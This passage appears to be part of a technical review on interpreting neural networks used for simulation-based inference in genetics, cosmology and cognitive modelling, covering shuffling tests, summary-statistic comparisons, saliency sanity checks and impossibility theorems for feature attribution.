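ImaGene classifies a region as neutral, under moderate selection or under strong selection. Reordering the columns made no difference. When the values within each column were shuffled, which broke up the haplotypes, ImaGene labelled every test matrix neutral, which is no better than guessing if the classes are equally common. When the ones were grouped into a single block, it labelled every matrix as strongly selected. These opposite errors are good evidence that ImaGene relies on haplotype diversity. Shuffling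 within columns makes the chromosomes more diverse, as they tend to be without selection, while grouping the ones makes most chromosomes alike, as strong selection does. A general failure on unusual inputs would not obviously produce opposite errors.

The network disc-pg-gan also detects selection, but its performance did not change until the ones were in a block, and then it fell only slightly. Tran and colleagues found that the selected matrices often contained far fewer copies of the rarer variants than the neutral matrices, so counting ones was nearly enough to tell the two classes apart. They attribute this to the simulations, which made the classes too easy to separate. A network trained on them might do badly on real populations that differ in less obvious ways.

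The remaining network, by Flagel and colleagues, estimates three population sizes and the times of two changes in size. Neither reordering columns nor breaking up haplotypes had much effect on it, but its filters span only two neighbouring sites, so it was poorly suited to detecting long-range correlations anyway. When the shuffle destroyed the spread of variant frequencies, its estimates of all five parameters became substantially worse in all ten training runs. Hiding the edge of the padding worsened the estimates of two of the population sizes further. The network had learned to use the padding, which isn't necessarily a fault, since larger populations tend to have more variable sites.

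Shuffles suit constrained data because some of them are guaranteed to keep it valid, unlike changes to single entries. Reordering columns removes one known signal from the matrix the network receives, but the matrix still obeys every hard rule. Every column still varies, and the four-gamete rule still holds because it applies to pairs of columns regardless of their position.

The guarantee weakens further down the table. If two columns for four chromosomes are both (1, 1, 0, 0), shuffling the second gives one of six arrangements, four of which break the four-gamete rule. Shuffling all the entries can also produce columns that don't vary. With 20 chromosomes and a tenth of the entries equal to one, about 12% of columns would end up with no ones. Grouping leaves hardly any valid columns.

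The results are easier to interpret when a shuffle doesn't change performance. A network that still works after a shuffle can't depend on the signal that the shuffle destroyed, even if the shuffled matrix looks unlike the training data. If performance drops, the cause may be the lost signal or the matrix's difference from the training data. The order of the shuffles also limits the conclusions, because none of them destroys variant frequencies while leaving haplotypes intact.

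### Varying the physics of gravitational lenses

Another way to keep inputs valid is to change a physical property in the simulator and run it again. Jacobs, Glazebrook and colleagues (2022) did this in *Exploring the interpretability of deep neural networks used for gravitational lens finding* for two classifiers that had helped to find about 500 probable strong lenses in the Dark Energy Survey. The team trained both on simulated lenses, but for non-lenses used only elliptical galaxies for Network A and a varied sample of real objects for Network B. Their method, called a sensitivity probe, groups test images by a property such as brightness and plots the average score for the correct class. Where no suitable property is recorded, they alter the images directly.

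Varying the simulated telescope blur gave the most useful result. Both networks scored lenses lower when the blur was wider than in training, as expected, but also when it was narrower and the images were therefore sharper. The training simulations had a typical blur of about 1 arcsecond, whereas the survey images that the team later searched had about 0.8, so the team concluded that the search may have missed several lenses. A saliency map would not have revealed this, because the blur affects the whole image rather than one part of it.

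The team also multiplied the brightness in each colour band by a separate random factor. Accuracy on a balanced test set fell from nearly 100% to about 75% when the factors typically varied by 50%. This shows that colour affects the networks' accuracy, but it doesn't show which real lenses they would miss, because the altered colours were not physically realistic. Performance stayed almost the same for rings of lensed light between 1.0 and 2.7 arcseconds in size, but dropped noticeably for faint background galaxies and, in Network A, for very bright lensing galaxies.

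For comparison with saliency maps, Jacobs and colleagues blanked out a ring of pixels and varied its radius. Accuracy on lenses fell the most, to about 75%, when the ring covered the region between 1.3 and 2.1 arcseconds from the centre, where lensed arcs usually appear. A ring further out covered more pixels but reduced accuracy less, so the effect can't simply be a reaction to blank areas.

They also blanked out a central disc. Network A's average score for lenses was still 0.85 when the disc had a radius of 0.9 arcseconds, but it fell to 0.12 at 2 arcseconds. Hiding the inner 0.9 arcseconds lowered the score by only about 15%, and most of the drop came as the radius grew from 0.9 to 2 arcseconds, in agreement with the ring test. These figures imply nearly the opposite of the paper's conclusion that about 85% of the information Network A uses lies within 1 arcsecond.

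The probe tests only properties that someone has thought to vary. Grouping existing images by one property also lets others vary with it, since brighter lensing galaxies may also differ in mass or distance. New simulations that change one property at a time avoid that problem. The same procedure would work for a learned summary, with the summary's value plotted in place of the score.

### Removing a feature from a trained likelihood

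All these experiments have to put something in place of the missing data or else train again. Beck, Deistler and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient identification of informative features in simulation-based inference*, found a way to do neither, for analyses that use a list of known features. They train a network to estimate the likelihood of the features, p(x | θ), as a mixture of Gaussians. To remove some of the features, they split x into the part to keep, x₁, and the part to drop, x₂, and integrate over x₂. For Gaussians this only means deleting the corresponding entries from each mean and covariance matrix:

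p(x₁ | θ) ≈ Σₖ πₖ(θ) · N( x₁ ; μₖ,₁(θ), Σₖ,₁₁(θ) )

Here πₖ is the weight of component k. Multiplying by the prior gives the posterior given the remaining features. No values replace the removed features, so there is no off-distribution input and no mask to leak information. Beck and colleagues then measure how much each parameter's posterior has widened, using the interquartile range, and how much the whole posterior has changed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

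One test of the method used a linear model whose exact posterior is known. The model has three parameters and four noisy features. The averages of three features depend on θ₀, θ₁ and θ₁ + θ₂ respectively, and the average of the fourth doesn't depend on any parameter. Removing the feature for θ₀ returned that parameter to its prior, as it should. Removing the feature for θ₁ makes both θ₁ and θ₂ uncertain, even though that feature doesn't depend on θ₂, because without it one can't tell how much of θ₁ + θ₂ is due to θ₂. The estimated posteriors matched the exact ones closely.

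The realistic test used the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which describes how a nerve cell's voltage changes as ion channels open and close. The team summarised a voltage recording with ten features that physiologists commonly use. Removing the voltage at which the cell fires, or the number of times it fired, increased the uncertainty most, while removing spike height hardly mattered. The calculation took about 20 hours, whereas retraining the same kind of network without each feature in turn took 95 hours. When the retraining used normalising flows, it took 150 hours and the average resting voltage also proved important, so the ranking depends somewhat on the density estimator.

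A feature's measured importance also depends on which other features are present. When the team started with no features and repeatedly added the one that brought the posterior closest to the posterior from all ten, the resting voltage came first in run after run, ahead of the firing threshold. Yet with the Gaussian mixtures, the effect of removing it from the full set had not stood out, probably because the other nine features can largely make up for its absence.

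The method works well only if a mixture of Gaussians fits the likelihood, and it measures relative changes, so a tiny absolute change can look large when the posterior is very narrow. Like retraining, it measures how much the data constrain the parameters with and without a feature. Each output of a summary network could be treated as a feature, but the results would depend on how training happened to mix information about the parameters across the outputs. If two outputs each mix the mutation rate with the recombination rate, removing either one leaves both rates uncertain.

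## Comparisons with known summary statistics

Masking and shuffling show which parts of the data a network uses, but not what it computes from them. To identify this, researchers often calculate known statistics on the same simulated datasets and check whether the learned statistics vary with them. The comparison takes little computation and works for any network, but it is easy to overinterpret, even when the correct statistics are known from theory.

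### A network that had to find the sum of squares

In *Automatic physical inference with information maximising neural networks*, Charnock, Lavaux and Wandelt gave a network ten measurements from a Gaussian with mean zero and unknown variance θ, for which the sum of squares is sufficient. Any weighted sum of the measurements averages zero whatever the variance, so the network had to find a nonlinear function. Its training rewarded Fisher information, which measures how quickly a summary's average μ changes with the parameter, relative to the summary's scatter:

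F = (dμ/dθ)² / Var(s)

For the sum of squares of n measurements, F is n/(2θ²), which equals 5 when n = 10 and θ = 1. No summary can have a higher F. The network reached 5.15 ± 0.39 by the end of training, and the team attributes the excess over 5 to chance fluctuations in the simulated data.

The score alone isn't enough to identify the statistic, because the sum of absolute values would score 4.4, only about two error bars lower. The plot of the network's output against the exact sum of squares is better evidence. Across simulations with many different variances, the output rose with the sum of squares along a slight curve and was roughly that sum plus 58. The network had therefore approximately recovered the right statistic, up to a monotonic transformation. The points spread out at large values, probably because the roughly 1,000 training simulations were not varied enough.

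The team also applied a network trained on data with a variance of 2 to a dataset simulated with a variance of 1. The resulting posterior matched the exact one, which would be surprising if the network had only learned what typical training data look like.

### Three learned numbers for reaction times

*Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models* (Wu, Radev and Tuerlinckx, 2024) makes a similar comparison for a network trained by neural posterior estimation. The simulator is the drift diffusion model, which psychologists use to model quick decisions, such as judging which way a cloud of dots is moving. In the model, evidence fluctuates between two boundaries until it reaches one and triggers a response. The parameters are the average speed of the drift (v), the distance between the boundaries (a), and the time taken by everything except the decision,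 such as pressing the button.

An older shortcut, EZ-diffusion, calculates all three parameters from the proportion of correct responses and the mean and variance of their reaction times. Wu and colleagues gave their summary network three outputs to match these three statistics. They simulated 500 new datasets of 200 trials each and used half of them to train a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to predict the EZ statistics from the learned ones. On the other 250, its predictions correlated with the true values at above 0.9 for every statistic. A random forest suits this task because it can undo a nonlinear or mixed encoding, which comparing the statistics one by one could not.

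Wu and colleagues call the EZ statistics sufficient, but their own results suggest that the network learned more. Its typical error was 0.014 seconds for the non-decision time, compared with 0.045 for EZ-diffusion, and 0.076 for the boundary distance, compared with 0.128. Some of the gap may arise because the EZ formulas don't use the prior. But the non-decision time can't be longer than the shortest reaction time, which is hard to estimate from the mean and variance. Predicting the learned statistics from the EZ ones, the reverse of what the team did, would show how much the EZ statistics miss.

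The correlations also do not show which features of the data the learned summaries use. The expected proportion of correct responses is 1/(1 + e^(−av)), which depends only on the parameters. Under the study's prior, this formula alone would predict the observed proportion in 200 trials with a correlation of about 0.98, so any summary that held good estimates of the three parameters would pass the test.

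### Holding the parameters fixed

Two statistics can be strongly correlated even when they are computed from separate data. Suppose each dataset contains 200 independent Gaussian measurements with mean zero and standard deviation σ, where σ varies uniformly between 1 and 3 across datasets. Let s be the average square of the first 100 measurements and t the average square of the last 100. Across datasets, s and t have a correlation of 0.92 because both rise with σ, but they are uncorrelated among datasets with the same σ.

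The covariance of any two statistics splits in this way:

Cov(s, t) = E[ Cov(s, t | θ) ] + Cov( E[s | θ], E[t | θ] )

The second term arises because both statistics vary with the parameters. It will be large for any two useful summaries of the same parameter, so it provides almost no evidence about whether the network computes t. The first term is the agreement that remains once the parameters are fixed.

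As with retrieval, the control is to simulate a few hundred datasets at one parameter setting, calculate the correlation between the summary and t across them, and repeat this at several other settings. If the network computes t, its summary should also follow the chance fluctuations in t. In the decision model, the proportion of correct responses fluctuates by about 0.03 at fixed parameters but varies by about 0.13 across the prior. A random forest that could predict the small fluctuations would be much more convincing than one that predicts only the large differences. Zorrilla Matilla and colleagues used this control for their weak-lensing network, which is one reason their low correlations are informative.

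Even a high correlation at fixed parameters doesn't prove that the network computes t, because the simulator's hidden random draws can affect both t and the network's output. For example, at a fixed mutation rate, some samples have deeper family trees by chance. These samples tend to have more variable sites and more differences between pairs of chromosomes, so the output of a network that only counts variable sites would also correlate with the pairwise differences.

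### Cells, genomes and galaxies

Most comparisons concern problems where nobody knows what the network should have learned. Arruda, Alamoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-based inference of cell migration dynamics in complex spatial environments*, studied immune cells crawling through an array of tiny pillars towards a chemical attractant. Their simulator has four parameters: the strength of the attraction, the strength of the cell's random motion, how often that motion changes direction, and the cell's size. They interpreted the jointly trained summaries using LASSO, a linear regression whose penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Half of the summary's dimensions related mainly to the strength of attraction.

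This regression linked the summaries to the true parameters instead of to known statistics. A link to the parameters confirms that the summaries carry information about them, but it doesn't show which features of the cells' paths the network uses. The figure of one half could also change with another training run, which could mix the same information differently across the dimensions.

Arruda and colleagues compared the learned summaries with four hand-made ones: displacement, speed and two measures of direction. They estimated the parameters with four methods, simulated new cells from each posterior, and compared these with the original data. Measured by the hand-made statistics, all the simulations resembled the data about equally well. The learned summaries distinguished between them, and showed the largest mismatch for a method whose parameter estimates were poor. The learned summaries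 therefore seem to capture something that the hand-made ones miss, though it may not matter much for estimation. The normalised error was 0.20 for neural posterior estimation and 0.23 for ABC with the hand-made statistics, although the second figure comes from only three datasets.

In population genetics, Riley, Mathieson and Mathieson (2024), in *Interpreting generative adversarial networks to infer natural selection from genetic data*, examined a classifier that detects natural selection. They trained it to distinguish real from simulated genomes, then adjusted it with a few thousand simulations of selection. They correlated each of the 128 units in its last hidden layer with 61 standard statistics, including counts of rare variants, the spacing of variable sites and measures of linkage disequilibrium (correlations between sites). The largest correlations were about ±0.4, so no single statistic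 accounted for more than about 16% of the variation in any unit. Rare variants, linkage disequilibrium and the average difference between pairs of chromosomes usually had the strongest correlations.

Information about a statistic may be spread over many units, so the layer could contain it even if each unit's correlation with the statistic is low. Predicting each statistic from all 128 units at once, as Wu and colleagues did with their three outputs, would be a fairer test. Riley and colleagues also correlated the statistics with the classifier's final output, separately for each strength of selection. This is close to the fixed-parameter control, although recombination rates still varied. When selection was strong enough to detect easily, the output correlated strongly with the number of variants found on a single chromosome and with the average pairwise difference.

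*Learning Optimal and Interpretable Summary Statistics of Galaxy Catalogs with SBI* (Lehman, Krippendorf and colleagues, 2024) trains a graph network and a normalising flow together on 3,000 simulated galaxy catalogues. It reduces the learned summary to its principal components, the directions in which the summary varies most, and correlates these with the matter power spectrum. The relevant scales are k = 5–30 h/Mpc (wavelengths of roughly 1 to 6 million light years) in the abstract, but about 1–30 h/Mpc in the results section.

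These correlations are weak evidence that the network measures structure on those scales. Its input is the positions and velocities of galaxies, so it can't have measured the spectrum of all matter directly. Each simulation also has its own parameter values, and both the summary and the spectrum vary with the density of matter, so they could correlate even if the network doesn't measure structure on those scales. Testing this would require simulations that share parameter values and differ only in their initial conditions.

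A different control in the study worked well. The first components also correlated with two parameters for the strength of supernova feedback, which do not appear in the loss. The team applied a summary network trained on one set of simulations with gas physics to gravity-only versions of the same simulations, in which feedback has no effect. The correlations with feedback disappeared, but the correlation with matter density remained. If an accidental pattern in the choice of parameter values had caused the feedback correlations, they would have remained too.

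### Decodable information and used information

Even if a random forest or a regression can recover a statistic from the summary, the density estimator may not use it. Training does not penalise irrelevant information, so some of what these methods recover may be left over from how the network processes its input.

For example, the hidden units of the selection classifier, disc-pg-gan, correlated with linkage disequilibrium. But in the shuffling experiments, Tran and colleagues found that breaking up the correlations between sites left the network's performance unchanged, so this information wasn't necessary for classification, at least on their test simulations.

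The inference stage evidently made some use of the information in the galaxy summaries about σ₈, the parameter for the strength of clumping. One principal component of the summaries correlated with σ₈. Lehman and colleagues report that their model learned only the average value of σ₈, but their table of errors suggests that it learned more. Always guessing the middle of the prior, which runs from 0.6 to 1.0, would give a typical error of 0.115, while the model's errors on validation data were between 0.084 and 0.097.

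One can test directly whether the density estimator uses a known statistic by changing the learned summary. After fitting a direction in summary space that predicts the statistic, one can replace each dataset's value along that direction with the value from another dataset simulated with the same parameters, and measure how much the posterior changes. If it hardly changes, the density estimator doesn't rely on that direction. Swapping values between datasets is safer than adding an arbitrary amount, which could produce a summary vector unlike any the density estimator was trained on.

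A related question is whether a learned summary tells us anything about the parameters beyond what a known statistic already does. Sui, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *How to evaluate the sufficiency and complementarity of summary statistics*, answer this kind of question with conditional mutual information:

I(θ; t | s) = I(θ; s, t) − I(θ; s)

Each term on the right is the average amount by which a summary reduces uncertainty about the parameters. The two terms are estimated by training one density estimator on s and t together and another on s alone. If t is the learned summary and s the known statistic, a difference near zero means that t adds almost no information about the parameters to what s already provides. Swapping s and t tests whether the known statistic contains information that the learned summary lacks.

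Sui and colleagues checked the method on simulated Gaussian maps, for which the power spectrum is theoretically sufficient. They compared only hand-designed statistics. The power spectrum contained 3.09 units of information, and the scattering transform, a statistic based on wavelets, contained 2.62. The scattering transform added only 0.05 units beyond what the power spectrum provided, close to the theoretical value of zero.

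The measure detects when two statistics follow the same parameter but contain different information. In the example with two halves of a dataset, adding t to s would narrow the posterior by a factor of about √2, so the measure would be roughly 0.35 nats, correctly showing that t contains information that s lacks. But a value of zero in both directions shows only that the two summaries contain the same information about θ. They could still respond differently to data from outside the simulator.

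### Summaries designed to be read

Some cosmologists restrict a network's form so that they can interpret the result directly, instead of decoding the network after training. These restrictions all make the network somewhat less flexible, but not always less accurate.

*Adaptive wavelet distillation from neural networks through interpretations* (Ha, Singh et al., 2021) uses a trained network's saliency maps to design a simpler model. The method describes each input map as a sum of wavelets, which are short ripples at different positions and scales. It computes the gradient of the network's output with respect to the strength of each ripple, then adjusts the shape of the wavelet until only a few of these gradients are large. For convergence maps, the resulting filters resembled ones that cosmologists had designed to find density peaks. A model that only counted peaks using the learned filters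 estimated the matter density with a typical error of 0.0103, compared with 0.0116 for the original network.

Since the peak counter outperforms the network, the two can't be computing the same function. The peak counter is therefore a replacement for the network and at best a partial explanation of it. It keeps only one layer of filtering and discards how the peaks are arranged.

*C3NN-SBI*, by contrast, restricts the network from the start. Lehman, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *C3NN-SBI*, pass a convergence map through a single layer of filters and multiply the weighted values of two, three or four different pixels together. Averaging the products over the map gives the summaries. For two pixels in a single-channel map, the result is

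c = ½ Σ w(a) w(b) ξ(b − a), summed over all pairs of different positions a and b in the filter

where w is the learned filter and ξ(r) is the average product of two pixels separated by r. Each average is therefore a weighted sum of correlations between a known number of points. The team scored the networks by a figure of merit that rises as the constraints on three parameters tighten. Over 200 simulated surveys, adding products of three pixels raised it by a median of 75%, and adding products of four raised it by a further 31%. When the team randomised the phases of the waves that make up the maps, which destroys everything except the power spectrum, most of these gains vanished.

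The separation by number of points isn't perfect, because the summary also includes the standard deviation of each average across patches of sky. The team notes that for products of N pixels this can contain information about 2N points, so some four-point information may already be present at the two-point stage. The largest version, with 40 filters, also has 320 outputs, which is a lot to interpret. The design excludes anything that products of up to four pixels can't express, and an ordinary convolutional network trained on the same simulations gave tighter constraints.

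Neural marked statistics use a network to reweight the density field before computing a power spectrum as the final summary. In *Interpretable Equivariant Marks for Contrastive Cosmological Inference* (Semenzato, Wandelt and colleagues, 2026), the weight at each point depends on four local features: the density, how steeply it changes, how elongated the surrounding structure is, and whether that structure is more like a filament or a sheet. Separate small networks process the features, and the model sums their outputs and one interaction term. The constraint on σ₈ was 2.9 times tighter than with earlier hand-made weights, but this advantage disappeared for many of the comparisons when the analysis included smaller scales.

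The team points out that one can read each feature's exact contribution, "rather than a saliency proxy", and that density contributes most. But the size of a feature's contribution to the weight doesn't measure how much information it adds. When the team removed the features that depend on direction, which looked minor in the pictures, the uncertainty on σ₈ rose by about half. The team therefore needed an ablation to show which terms mattered, even though one can read the model term by term. The model is also limited to local features and to a power spectrum as its final summary.

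The neural field scattering transform is the least restricted in the shape of its filters. An ordinary scattering transform filters a map with fixed wavelets, takes absolute values, filters again and averages, so its outputs measure how much structure there is at one scale and how that structure clusters at another. *Learning Balanced Field Summaries of the Large-Scale Structure* (Craigie, Ting and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed wavelets with smooth filters that a small network learns. On test data, this raised the average posterior density by 16%. The outputs keep their place in the hierarchy of scales, but the learned filters have to be plotted to see what kind of structure they pick out. The transform still allows only two rounds of filtering and averages over orientations, so it can't adapt to patterns that need more rounds or depend on absolute direction.

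### Known answers as benchmarks for explanations

Saliency maps and activation maximisation could also be tested on problems with a known sufficient statistic. If that statistic is the sum of squares, its saliency map is twice the data. A network that has learned a smooth increasing function of the sum has the same map up to scale, so the map of a perfectly trained network must be exactly proportional to the data.

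The ten test measurements published for the variance problem illustrate how sensitive this check could be. The largest in magnitude is −1.476 and the smallest is −0.056, so the correct gradients differ by a factor of up to 26. A network that had learned the sum of absolute values would have gradients of equal size, and the cosine similarity between its map and the correct one would be 0.82 instead of 1. Fisher information separates the two statistics less clearly. The check would also show how noisy an ordinary network's gradients are when its outputs are nearly right.

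Norm-bounded activation maximisation favours no particular pattern when applied to the exact sum of squares. A trained network only approximates that function, however, so ascent would move towards the directions in which the network overestimates it. If different starts all led to one pattern, that pattern would reflect the approximation error, and a researcher who didn't know the true statistic might well publish it as the learned feature.

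The decision model offers a harder test with realistic data. Its three EZ statistics are a poor standard, since the network seems to use more than they contain, but the likelihood is known. For reaction times, the gradient of the exact posterior mean is

∂E[θ | x]/∂xᵢ = Cov( θ, ∂ log p(x | θ)/∂xᵢ | x )

One can estimate the right-hand side from posterior samples, which Wu and colleagues had already drawn with a standard sampling method to check their network's accuracy. This would give a correct saliency map for each parameter estimate, which could be compared with the network's map. Gaussian maps like those of Sui and colleagues would allow the same comparison for images, with the power spectrum as the known answer.

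The studies of the variance network and the decision model compared outputs and posteriors, but didn't use their known answers to test either explanation method. Ha and colleagues came closest to such a test. They generated random signals and a response that depended on a few coefficients of a particular wavelet, trained a network to predict the response, and tried to recover the wavelet from the network's gradients. Their method started from three different filters and moved considerably closer to the true wavelet each time. In two cases the result was almost indistinguishable from it.

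This is encouraging for gradients, but the test was easy. One of the two successful starting points was the true wavelet with added noise. The team also chose the penalty strengths by minimising the distance to the true wavelet, which nobody could do in a real application. A stricter test would fix those settings in advance and include networks trained on other statistics, so that an explanation method could give the wrong answer.

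## Tests of whether explanations follow the network

Few scientific problems have a known sufficient statistic to check an explanation against, so computer scientists have developed tests that don't need one. They change the network and check whether its explanation changes too, look for networks that behave differently but have the same explanation, or ask people to predict a unit's response. Most of these tests used image classifiers, so their results need some adjustment before they apply to summary networks.

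### Replacing the trained weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced a test for image classifiers. They randomised a network's weights layer by layer, starting from the output, recomputed the saliency maps at each stage and compared them with the originals. Zorrilla Matilla and colleagues used this test to choose between saliency methods for their weak-lensing network.

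In a companion test, Adebayo's team randomised the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so its saliency maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed substantially in both tests |
| GradCAM, a coarse map based on the last convolutional layer | Changed in both tests |
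| Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back | Hardly changed with random weights; still highlighted plausible areas with shuffled labels |
| Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the previous two maps | Hardly changed with random weights |
| Input times gradient and integrated gradients | Signs changed, but the outline of the object remained |

For the methods with mixed results, the outcome depended on how similarity was measured. The rank correlation between signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. With absolute values it stayed much higher, and a person could still make out the photographed bird in the maps. Adebayo and colleagues explain that these methods roughly multiply the gradient by the input, so the input remains visible whatever the gradient is.

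One can calculate how large this effect would be for scientific data. Suppose two networks have nothing in common, and their gradients are independent Gaussian random numbers. Multiplying both by the same dataset gives two signed maps that are uncorrelated. But if the pixels of the dataset are also Gaussian with mean zero, the absolute values of the maps have a correlation of 2/(π + 2), or 0.39. For a table of zeros and ones in which a fraction p of the entries are ones, the correlation is

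(2/π)(1 − p) / (1 − 2p/π)

If two networks have independent, zero-mean Gaussian gradients, the absolute values of their gradient × input maps have a correlation of about 0.61 across a binary haplotype matrix in which a tenth of the entries are ones. Unsigned maps of a sparse haplotype matrix can therefore look alike even if the networks are unrelated.

The weak-lensing team found a correlation of −0.003 for input times gradient, which suggests that they compared signed maps. They then squared the values, which removed their signs, to find what share of the total came from pixels of each density. In a purely Gaussian map with random gradients, pixels more than three standard deviations above zero would contribute about 1.5% of the total. The team found 68% in noisy maps, so the network probably accounts for much of that figure. But lensing maps have more dense pixels than Gaussian ones, so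 the shares from the randomised network would be a better comparison.

Plain gradients can also show structure in an untrained network. Adebayo and colleagues derived this for a single convolutional layer whose outputs are set to zero when negative and then summed. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby filter outputs are positive. That pattern changes at an edge, so edges stand out even with random weights. The finding that gradients were largest at the boundaries of ionised hydrogen bubbles therefore needs to be checked against gradients from an untrained network.

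### Disputes over the randomisation test

Passing the test is weak evidence that a map follows the network, since a map of fresh random noise would also pass. Researchers can also design methods to pass it. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified input times gradient so that the outline of a handwritten digit disappeared when the network was trained on randomised data. This change removes a known fault but doesn't show that the remaining map is correct.

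Researchers also dispute how to measure similarity. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) points out that only two of the original methods fully passed, and that some numerical scores registered a change where the maps looked much the same. According to *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022), Yona and Greenfeld showed in 2021 that the outcome depends on the distribution of the data, so the test can't be the only basis for comparing methods. For example, the formula for binary tables gives a correlation due to the input alone of 0.61 when a tenth of the entries equal one, but 0.47 when half do. Yona and Greenfeld did not reject the test, and researchers still use it routinely, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

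*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) is closer to parameter estimation because it explains the continuous coordinates of a box around an object. It tested several saliency methods, and a smoothed version of guided backpropagation failed on one of the detectors. A method that passes on one architecture may therefore fail on another.

If a summary network's last layer is linear, randomising it often just produces new mixtures of the same features, which a retrained density estimator could still use. The saliency map of every coordinate would change even though little information had been lost. Randomising deeper layers is more informative. Explaining an output with a fixed meaning, such as a parameter estimate, also helps.

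The equivalent of shuffling labels is shuffling the parameter values among simulated datasets. The test requires a fixed set of simulations small enough for the network to memorise. With fresh simulations at every training step, the network would learn only to return the prior, and its summary could be almost anything.

### Networks altered to show a false picture

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, altered networks so that activation maximisation produced pictures unrelated to what their units normally detect. In one example, a unit A responds to photographs of feathers, but its maximising image is a doughnut. The circuit combines an existing feather unit F, a doughnut unit D and a small classifier E, which outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for synthesised images. It can be written as

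A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E))

where k is a large constant. For a photograph, the first term is zero and A equals F. For a synthesised image, the second term is zero and A equals D. The search starts from noise, which E easily recognises as synthetic, so it climbs towards the doughnut.

The team installed such circuits throughout the last layer of Inception-V1, an image classifier. E was right 99.49% of the time, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also replace D with a fixed pattern, such as the Mona Lisa.

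Their other method needs no classifier. It adds units that stay inactive on natural images but switch on at the much higher activations that gradient ascent reaches. In one layer of another network, ResNet-50, gradient ascent then produced nearly the same image for all 512 units, while accuracy did not change.

One objection is that ordinary training doesn't insert circuits designed to deceive. Geirhos and colleagues accept that such tampering may rarely be plausible and present it as a proof of concept, so they also tested an unaltered Inception-V1. For each class, they compared the activations in every layer for a synthesised image with those for photographs of that class. They scaled the similarity so that 1 meant as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 meant as similar as photographs of different classes. The similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the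 layers and rose only in the last third.

This is more relevant to ordinary networks than the tampering, but it doesn't show that the pictures are wrong. Photographs of aeroplanes often share a background of sky, which a synthesised image doesn't need to include, so some of the difference may be harmless. The team argues that a good picture should at least match photographs in the layers that respond to parts of objects. They tested only the last-layer units of one network, with one method of synthesis.

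The silent units show a real risk for summary networks, because gradient ascent can easily produce datasets outside the range of the simulations, where training does little to constrain the output. Researchers could also easily adapt the similarity check by comparing the hidden activations for a synthesised dataset with those for high-scoring simulations. Random simulations with the same parameter values would provide the lower reference point.

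### What the highest and lowest inputs reveal

Geirhos and colleagues also asked how much anyone could learn from perfect activation maximisation. Suppose a function f takes inputs between 0 and 1 and returns a number between 0 and 1. A user receives an input that minimises f, an input that maximises f, and its value at each, and must predict f for other inputs.

Always guessing halfway between the minimum and maximum gives an error of at most half the range. The team proved that no rule can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general, even if the user knows that f is monotonic or piecewise linear. For any rule and any such f, another function in the same class has the same minimum and maximum, but the rule's largest error on it is at least half its range. The user also can't reliably tell whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum. In the team's table of function classes,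 the exceptions to both results are constant functions and linear functions of a single input. Functions that can change only slowly are an exception to the second result only.

The mean, the mean square and the product of ten numbers between 0 and 1 illustrate the problem. All three reach their minimum of 0 when every number is 0 and their maximum of 1 when every number is 1. But when every number is 0.5, they equal 0.5, 0.25 and about 0.001 respectively.

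The theorem concerns guarantees, so it doesn't show that a typical trained network's behaviour can't be predicted from its extremes. It also assumes that the user sees only those extremes, but Roxlo and Reece used many synthesised collisions to suggest a formula, then checked the formula against the unit's values. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthesised pictures to explore rather than to confirm, and combining them with real examples, though they note that others have found ways to manipulate real examples too.

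The image that maximises a unit can also be misleading when nobody has tampered with the network. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes an example from Huszár of a unit that detects Gaussian noise but whose maximising image may be a plain grey square. This happens if the unit computes the log probability density of the noise, −½Σx² plus a constant, where x is each pixel's deviation from grey. A typical noise image with 10,000 pixels then scores about 5,000 below the grey square, even though it is the kind of image the unit detects.

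### What attributions cannot settle

A positive attribution may seem to mean that raising an entry would raise the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this inference can be no better than guessing. Their theorem concerns a user who wants to know how a model f behaves when feature j moves by up to δ from its current value xⱼ. The user has two candidate behaviours in mind, g₀ and g₁, such as rising and falling, and must choose between them from the attribution alone. The theorem assumes the following:

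- The attribution method is complete, so the attributions add up to f(x) minus the average of f over the baseline distribution.
- The method is linear. If f is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.
- Feature j can take any value in an open interval containing xⱼ − δ to xⱼ + δ, and the baseline has positive probability on the part of that interval more than δ from xⱼ.
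- The class of possible models is rich enough. For each candidate g, it includes every model that equals g(xⱼ′) whenever feature j has a value xⱼ′ within δ of xⱼ, whatever the other features are, and is a continuous piecewise linear function with two pieces elsewhere.

Any test that uses only the attribution therefore has specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity. Specificity is the test's lowest probability of accepting g₀ among all models that behave like g₀, and sensitivity is its lowest probability of rejecting g₀ among all models that behave like g₁. A coin flip achieves equality, so no such test can guarantee better performance than a coin flip.

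For a model with one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal f(x) − f(b), where b is the baseline. Suppose f(x) = 0 and f is rising at x. If f(b) = −5, the attribution is 5, and if f(b) = 5, it is −5, even if f is identical near x in both cases. The attribution depends on the value of f at the baseline, which can be far from x, so it is not a reliable guide to how f behaves near x.

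Integrated gradients and SHAP are complete and linear. So is GradientSHAP if one computes its average exactly. The plain gradient is not complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can always distinguish a sensitive feature from an insensitive one if the changes are small enough.

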